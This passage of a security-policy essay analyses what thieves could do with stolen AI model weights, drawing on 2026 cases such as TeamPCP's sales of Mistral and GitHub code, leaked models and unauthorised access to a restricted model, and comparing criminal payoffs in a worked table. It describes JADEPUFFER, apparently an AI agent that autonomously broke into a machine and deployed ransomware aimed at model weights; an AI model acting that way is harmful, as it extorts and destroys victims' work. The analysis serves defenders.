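| Recall | A patch protects updated machines | None; defenders can only fix flaws in advance | Easier | More harmful |
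| Range of use | One kind of break-in | Many kinds of work, legal and illegal | Easier, and to more than one buyer | More harmful |
| Alternatives | Few for a working zero-day | Open-weight models and distillation | Much harder, except for restricted or unreleased models | Less additional harm where a free model is as good |

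## What thieves could do with stolen weights, judged by AI thefts so far

No one has publicly offered a leading model's weights for sale, but criminals have stolen source code from AI companies, outsiders have used a restricted model without permission, and several older or smaller models have ended up on the internet. These cases give some idea of what a thief could do with stolen weights. The thief could auction them, sell them privately, demand money from their owner, run the model, publish the weights or do nothing with them.

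### Auctioning the file

In May 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP offered to sell source code it said it had stolen from Mistral, the French AI company. TeamPCP specialises in supply chain attacks, in which hackers tamper with software that other companies build into their own. According to Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), a worm caused infected versions of Mistral's software packages to appear online on 11 and 12 May. The attack involved one developer's device but did not affect the company's wider infrastructure, and Mistral closed its investigation on 14 May.

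TeamPCP's advertisement appeared at about the same time. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* reports that the group offered about 5 gigabytes of files in some 450 repositories, the folders where developers keep a project's code. Names such as "mistral-finetune-internal" suggested software for training and running models. The group asked for $25,000, promised to sell to only one buyer, and threatened to publish everything if nobody bought it within a week. It offered no samples and told buyers to confirm its identity from traces of its earlier attacks.

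Apart from the missing samples, these terms were much better for buyers than the Shadow Brokers'. Losing bidders would pay nothing, the sale had a deadline, and a small company could afford the price. The group also invited Mistral to buy, promising to "shred these permanently" if it paid, according to PixelMind AI's *TeamPCP Hackers Put 450 Mistral AI Repos and 5GB of Source Code*. Mistral could easily have afforded the price. Toolradar's *Mistral AI in the Media*, a digest of press coverage, includes an April report that valued the company at $13.8 billion, more than 500,000 times the asking price.

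It isn't publicly clear whether TeamPCP found a buyer or carried out its threat. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reported only that Mistral had confirmed the infected packages and said its core systems and user data were unaffected. On 17 September, an advertisement titled "Selling mistral.ai Source Code" appeared on a criminal forum. *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported that Mistral denied any intrusion, and *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) noted that the code looked a lot like the material from May. The seller might have been TeamPCP, a customer reselling the files, or a stranger charging for something already circulating. In any of these cases, a buyer couldn't count on being the only person with the code.

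The price of Mistral's code is also a poor guide to the price of weights. A thief with a stolen model could use the company's internal software to run it, but the software can't produce answers without the weights. Mistral already gives away the weights of some of its models, so it has fewer secrets to steal than a company that publishes none.

TeamPCP soon offered more code for sale, this time from GitHub, the code-sharing site that also makes the AI coding assistant Copilot. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the group wanted at least $50,000 for about 4,000 repositories. The group again promised to delete its copy after one sale, or to publish the files if nobody bought them. GitHub confirmed on 20 May that hackers had taken about 3,800 repositories, so buyers at least knew the theft was real.

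Accounts of the sale also mention $95,000 but disagree about what it was. Hackread gave it as the asking price. A group member called "T" described it as the highest offer so far, according to Yalon's *TeamPCP Interview Transcript*. Black & White Path's *GitHub Breach Aftermath* claims that the extortion group LAPSUS$ bought the data for that amount.

A sale to LAPSUS$ seems unlikely. Daily Security Review's *Lapsus$ Lists GitHub Internal Repos for Sale, Copilot Source Included* reports that LAPSUS$ advertised the repositories on its own site on 13 June and was still looking for a buyer. In the advertisement, which Security Arsenal's *GITHUB INTERNAL* reproduces, LAPSUS$ repeated the threat to publish the files for free. A group that had just paid $95,000 for the files would be unlikely to make that threat, so LAPSUS$ was more probably helping TeamPCP sell them.

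The claimed offer is also odd because a group that wanted money as quickly as possible, as T told Yalon it did, should have accepted nearly twice its minimum price. Perhaps the bidder couldn't pay, or the group invented the offer to attract higher ones. SOCRadar's *GITHUB INTERNAL* (2026), a tracking page, marked the data as leaked about a week after the June advertisement. This is weak evidence that LAPSUS$ published the data, because the page is automated.

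An auction suits a group that steals often, wants quick money and has a name buyers recognise. TeamPCP met these conditions and chose sensible terms, but neither sale is a documented success, and even the most optimistic figure is below $100,000.

### Selling it privately

A thief who wanted more money and less publicity would look for one rich customer. Peter Williams sold his employer's exploits this way and received about $1.3 million. Someone selling weights would need a customer with enough processors to run the model, and would have to be reasonably sure the customer wasn't an undercover police officer.

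An employee might find this easier than an outside hacker would. Like Williams, the employee would know which version was worth taking and could explain how to use it. But an employee is easier to identify, because few people have access to the weights.

Hackers with stolen weights would probably look for buyers first through criminals they already knew. T told Yalon that working with other groups made it easier to sell information quickly, and called LAPSUS$ "very reliable". Such contacts are useful for selling stolen passwords, which many criminals can use. But few of those criminals could pay millions of dollars for a model, so the thief would still need an introduction to a government or a large company. No broker seems to publish prices for weights, as Operation Zero did for exploits.

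Some thieves might refuse to deal with certain governments. T called the Iranian and Israeli governments evil, and said that the group had, mostly for fun, spread a program that destroys data on Iranian computers. A seller with strong political opinions has fewer possible customers, although a high price may make him care less about politics.

A government might also prefer to steal the weights itself, because it would then know where the copy came from and wouldn't have to trust a criminal to keep quiet. Buying could still appeal to a government with plenty of processors but less skilled hackers. Both sides would want to keep the sale secret.

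### Demanding money from the owner

The developer is the easiest buyer to convince, because the thief can send it a small piece of the file to compare with the original. Arrow's problem doesn't arise, since the developer already has the information. The thief is offering to sell a promise not to give the file to anyone else.

A thief's promise to delete a stolen file is worth little because nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy. When Britain's National Crime Agency took over the servers of the ransomware gang LockBit in February 2024, it found data from victims who had paid. Even a thief who intends to keep the promise may have shared the file with a partner, or may lose it to another thief.

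A thief's promise of secrecy may be worth slightly more for weights than for other stolen data, because free models will soon catch up and the developer might need only a few months of secrecy. The developer could pay in monthly instalments, as Operation Zero did with Williams, so the thief would lose money by publishing early. But the thief could still sell copies secretly, and the developer would be funding a criminal who might rob it again. If the model were dangerous, paying would do even less to protect the public, since a spy or terrorist who bought a copy would keep the purchase secret.

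TeamPCP claimed to have no interest in extortion. T told Yalon that the group started by encrypting victims' files and demanding money, but now earned as much with less work by stealing and selling information. However, he also said that GitHub could have made an offer if it wanted to keep its code private. Inviting the owner to outbid other buyers while threatening to publish is hard to distinguish from demanding a ransom.

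#### JADEPUFFER and the destruction of models

Some criminals demand money for a model without stealing it. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described an attacker it calls JADEPUFFER, which seemed to be an AI agent working largely by itself. The attacker broke into a machine through Langflow, a tool for building applications with language models, and prepared to encrypt the files it found there (Clark, 2026, *JADEPUFFER evolves*).

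JADEPUFFER couldn't download its ransomware to the machine in the usual way, so it wrote six versions of a workaround program in less than five and a half minutes, each correcting a fault in the one before. The ransomware, ENCFORGE, looks for about 180 types of file, including the most common formats for model weights. The ransom note gives the owner seven days to make contact before the attacker deletes the decryption key.

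ENCFORGE has no means of sending files anywhere, and Sysdig saw no sign that the attacker had copied any data. Unlike someone selling stolen weights, the attacker doesn't have to move a terabyte past the owner's monitoring, find a buyer or run the model. The owner also has a more definite reason to pay, because a working key would restore files that would otherwise be lost.

However, the method works only on an owner without a backup, which rules out most developers of leading models. Clark estimates that rebuilding a typical company's customised model costs $75,000 to $500,000, which sets a rough limit on the ransom, apart from losses while the model is unavailable. The victim also has to believe that the key exists. In JADEPUFFER's previous attack, on a database, the attacker never stored the key, so paying would have been pointless.

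Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* calls JADEPUFFER's earlier attack the first documented ransomware campaign that a language model ran from start to finish. But Sysdig named no company that had lost a model. The machine may have been a decoy, because Clark mentions that the attacker had understood text planted there before. JADEPUFFER is good evidence that someone wants to hold models to ransom, but not that doing so makes money.

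### Running the model or renting out access

A spy agency or a rival developer might steal weights to use them itself. It would need expensive processors but no buyer. The closest real case is the unauthorised use of Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in April 2026, although the people involved never had its weights.

The group that accessed Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly got in by guessing where it was online (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* adds that they recognised the pattern of Anthropic's web addresses. A worker at one of Anthropic's contractors helped them by using shared accounts and access keys belonging to authorised contractors. The group then used Mythos continuously, but not for cyberattacks.

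So curiosity alone may lead people to break into a model, and some of them won't try to sell what they find. Their silence also shows how hard such cases would be to count. One security expert told Fortune that if a random online forum could get access, China must already have done so. That was a guess, but a foreign intelligence service would have had even less reason to talk about it.

Using somebody else's account leaves the user open to the developer's monitoring, but the developer or the account's owner pays for the computation.

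Cheap stolen accounts make it difficult to earn money by renting out a stolen model. The Financial Times has reported that sellers offer stolen AI accounts at discounts of up to 97%. To match that discount and still make a profit, a thief with stolen weights would have to run the model for less than 3% of what the developer charges. Most stolen accounts may sell for more than this, but their sellers still don't have to rent processors.

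The supply of accounts is also large. The malicious packages that TeamPCP spread in May collected passwords and access keys for cloud services, some of which could give access to AI models. T told Yalon that it didn't matter if companies cancelled stolen passwords in large numbers, because the group would break in again. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic also accused Chinese developers of using fake accounts to distill Claude.

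Customers who want a model without safeguards might pay more for stolen weights, but they can't easily tell which model they are renting. Google Threat Intelligence Group investigated Xanthorox, a service advertised to criminals as a private, custom-built AI, and found that it ran on other companies' models, including Google's Gemini. Its sellers didn't need to steal or train a model to sell to these customers.

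For almost everyone without processors of their own and a need for secrecy, a stolen account is therefore the cheaper choice.

### Publishing the file

The people responsible for the best-known leaks of model weights between 2022 and 2024 gave the files away, and none of them is known to have tried to sell the weights first.

The earliest leak came from NovelAI, a company that sold AI-written stories and anime-style pictures. In October 2022, days after it launched its image generator, hackers stole its code and models. The files spread through BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another. Hobbyists ran the image model at home, trained it further and merged it with others, and many later anime models descended from it. NovelAI stayed in business and later released better versions.

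Meta's LLaMA language model leaked next, in March 2023, about a week after the company announced it. Someone posted a download link on 4chan, and someone else proposed adding it to Meta's own GitHub page. Within days a programmer had written software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop. Meta demanded that websites remove copies, but the model had already spread widely. In June two American senators asked the company to explain the leak and warned of fraud and malicious software. Meta published the weights of its successor, Llama 2, in July, so the leak gave the public a LLaMA model about four months before Meta released one itself.

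In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a language model named Miqu to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said an employee of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model. The leaked copy was compressed and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that helps a developer recognise its own models. Mensch good-humouredly suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral. The company released a stronger model the following month.

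Nothing like WannaCry followed any of these leaks, though all three models were far less capable than today's. This is some reassurance about the release of an ordinary model, but very little about the release of one that can find and exploit vulnerabilities as well as Mythos. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks seem to have come from people with legitimate access, so strong defences against outside hackers wouldn't have prevented them.

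Weights could also, in principle, leak by accident. In March 2026 Anthropic mistakenly published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. The company told Fortune (2026) that this was a packaging error and not a security breach. However, a developer would be less likely to overlook a terabyte of weights in a software package.

Professional criminals publish stolen files too. Security Boulevard's *Checkmarx Confirms LAPSUS$ Hackers Leaked Its Stolen GitHub Data* (2026) reports that LAPSUS$ released 96 gigabytes of data from Checkmarx, a security company. Investigators traced the theft to passwords stolen in an earlier TeamPCP attack. Publishing one victim's files earns nothing directly, but it gives the next victim a reason to take the group's threats seriously.

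### Keeping the file

A thief might also do nothing with the weights, perhaps out of fear or in the hope of a better opportunity. Hackers stole the source code of the video game Grand Theft Auto V from Rockstar Games in 2022. According to the Overclocking.com article *GTA 5*, the code appeared online on Christmas Eve, just over a year after the theft. The hackers had leaked other material much earlier, so it seems that they, or someone they had shared the code with, held back the most valuable part.

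Thieves who wait to use or sell a stolen file risk it losing value. The security company CrowdSec (2026) learned on 16 September that someone had leaked private source code stolen from it in May. It told customers that most of the code had changed significantly in those four months. The weights of a leading model would also lose much of their market value in that time, but a government that feared losing access to foreign AI could keep a copy in case that happened.

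Keeping stolen weights is risky even if the thief never uses them. Australian police found 100 terabytes of data at one address when they searched the homes of two alleged TeamPCP members in August 2026, according to ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026). A stolen model with a trillion parameters might take up only 1% of that space, but it would be very incriminating.

### Comparing the payoffs

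A simple calculation with invented numbers helps to compare these options. Suppose that a criminal group has stolen the weights of a leading model that is already on public sale. The group would regard an arrest as equivalent to losing $1 million. It has already taken the risk of stealing the file, so it counts only the extra risk that each option adds:

expected gain = chance of payment × price − cost − added chance of arrest × $1,000,000

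| Option | Chance of payment × price | Cost | Added arrest risk × $1 million | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open auction | 10% × $100,000 = $10,000 | $0 | 3% = $30,000 | −$20,000 |
| Private sale | 10% × $2,000,000 = $200,000 | $20,000 | 5% = $50,000 | $130,000 |
| Extortion of the owner | 5% × $5,000,000 = $250,000 | $10,000 | 15% = $150,000 | $90,000 |
| Renting out access for three months | 50% × $200,000 = $100,000 | $85,000 | 10% = $100,000 | −$85,000 |
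| Publishing | $0 | $0 | 2% = $20,000 | −$20,000 |
| Keeping the file | $0 | $0 | 0.5% = $5,000 | −$5,000 |

The auction price is close to the best offer that TeamPCP claimed for GitHub's code. Renting out access costs $39 an hour in total for 13 processors. Extortion is the riskiest option because the group must negotiate with a victim who may be working with the police. All the other figures are guesses, and the ranking depends on them.

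A private sale comes out best, but it wouldn't stay best for long. If a comparable free model reduced the price to $500,000, the expected gain would fall from $130,000 to a loss of $20,000. Even at the full price, the group should try to sell only if it thinks it has more than a 3.5% chance of payment:

3.5% × $2,000,000 = $70,000

That just covers the $20,000 cost and the $50,000 arrest risk. A group that knows no suitable buyer could easily be below that level.

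The ranking also changes if the police can't reach the thief. Without any risk of arrest, extortion would be worth $240,000 and a private sale $180,000. At the press conference about TeamPCP, an Australian police commander said the hackers his force deals with are typically in countries where it can't have them arrested. Such hackers have more reason to try extorting the owner than an employee living near the developer's offices.

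#### When publishing is the best choice left

If the group cares only about making money from this one file, publishing is never the best choice in the table. Even after every attempt to sell has failed, publishing brings in nothing and is riskier than keeping quiet. The group would do better to keep the file, and better still to delete it.

The calculation is different for a group that expects to steal again. Suppose it plans ten more sales at $50,000 each, and publishing this file would persuade future victims and buyers that its deadlines are real. If that raised its chance of payment by five percentage points each time, it would gain:

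10 × 5% × $50,000 = $25,000

Publishing the file raises the expected cost of arrest by only $15,000 compared with keeping it, so publishing would now be worthwhile. A group like TeamPCP therefore has more reason than a one-time thief to carry out its threats. But the added incentive is fairly weak in this example, which may help explain why LAPSUS$ was still threatening to release GitHub's code more than three weeks after TeamPCP first threatened to.

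Repeated sales also make arrest more likely. If each sale carried an independent 3% risk of arrest, the risk over 30 sales would be about 60% (1 − 0.97^30). Australian police arrested the two alleged TeamPCP members about five months after the group's major attacks began. The Record's *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* reports that the men, aged 21 and 23, face 14 charges between them. According to SOCRadar's *TeamPCP Arrests*, the most serious charge, dealing with the proceeds of crime, carries up to 20 years in prison. T had told Yalon that, given the risks and rewards, it would soon be time to stop.

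#### Thieves who want something other than money

Publishing has value in itself to a thief who wants attention. Using the numbers in the table, publishing is better than keeping the file if the thief values the publicity at more than $15,000, and better than a private sale if the thief values it at more than $150,000. Such a thief doesn't need to wait for sales to fail before publishing, and an early release gets more attention because the model is still among the best in the world.

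Such a thief can also benefit from an auction even if nobody bids, as the Shadow Brokers may have. So a developer that receives a threat can't assume that the thief will accept money, or that the threat is a bluff because carrying it out would be unprofitable.

Thieves with political motives don't all want to publish the weights either. Someone who believes powerful AI should be available to everyone would want to release them, as would someone trying to embarrass the developer or its government. A state that wants an advantage over its rivals would keep the weights secret, because publishing them would give everyone else the same model. If the developer discovered the theft and the model became outdated, the state would lose less by publishing, but it would still risk revealing how it got in.

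Motives can be hard to judge from what thieves say. T insisted that TeamPCP was motivated by money, but he also said that its members didn't need to be rich, that some donated their profits and that he was angry at the governments his group attacked. A thief with such mixed motives might try to sell a model for a week and then release it out of spite.
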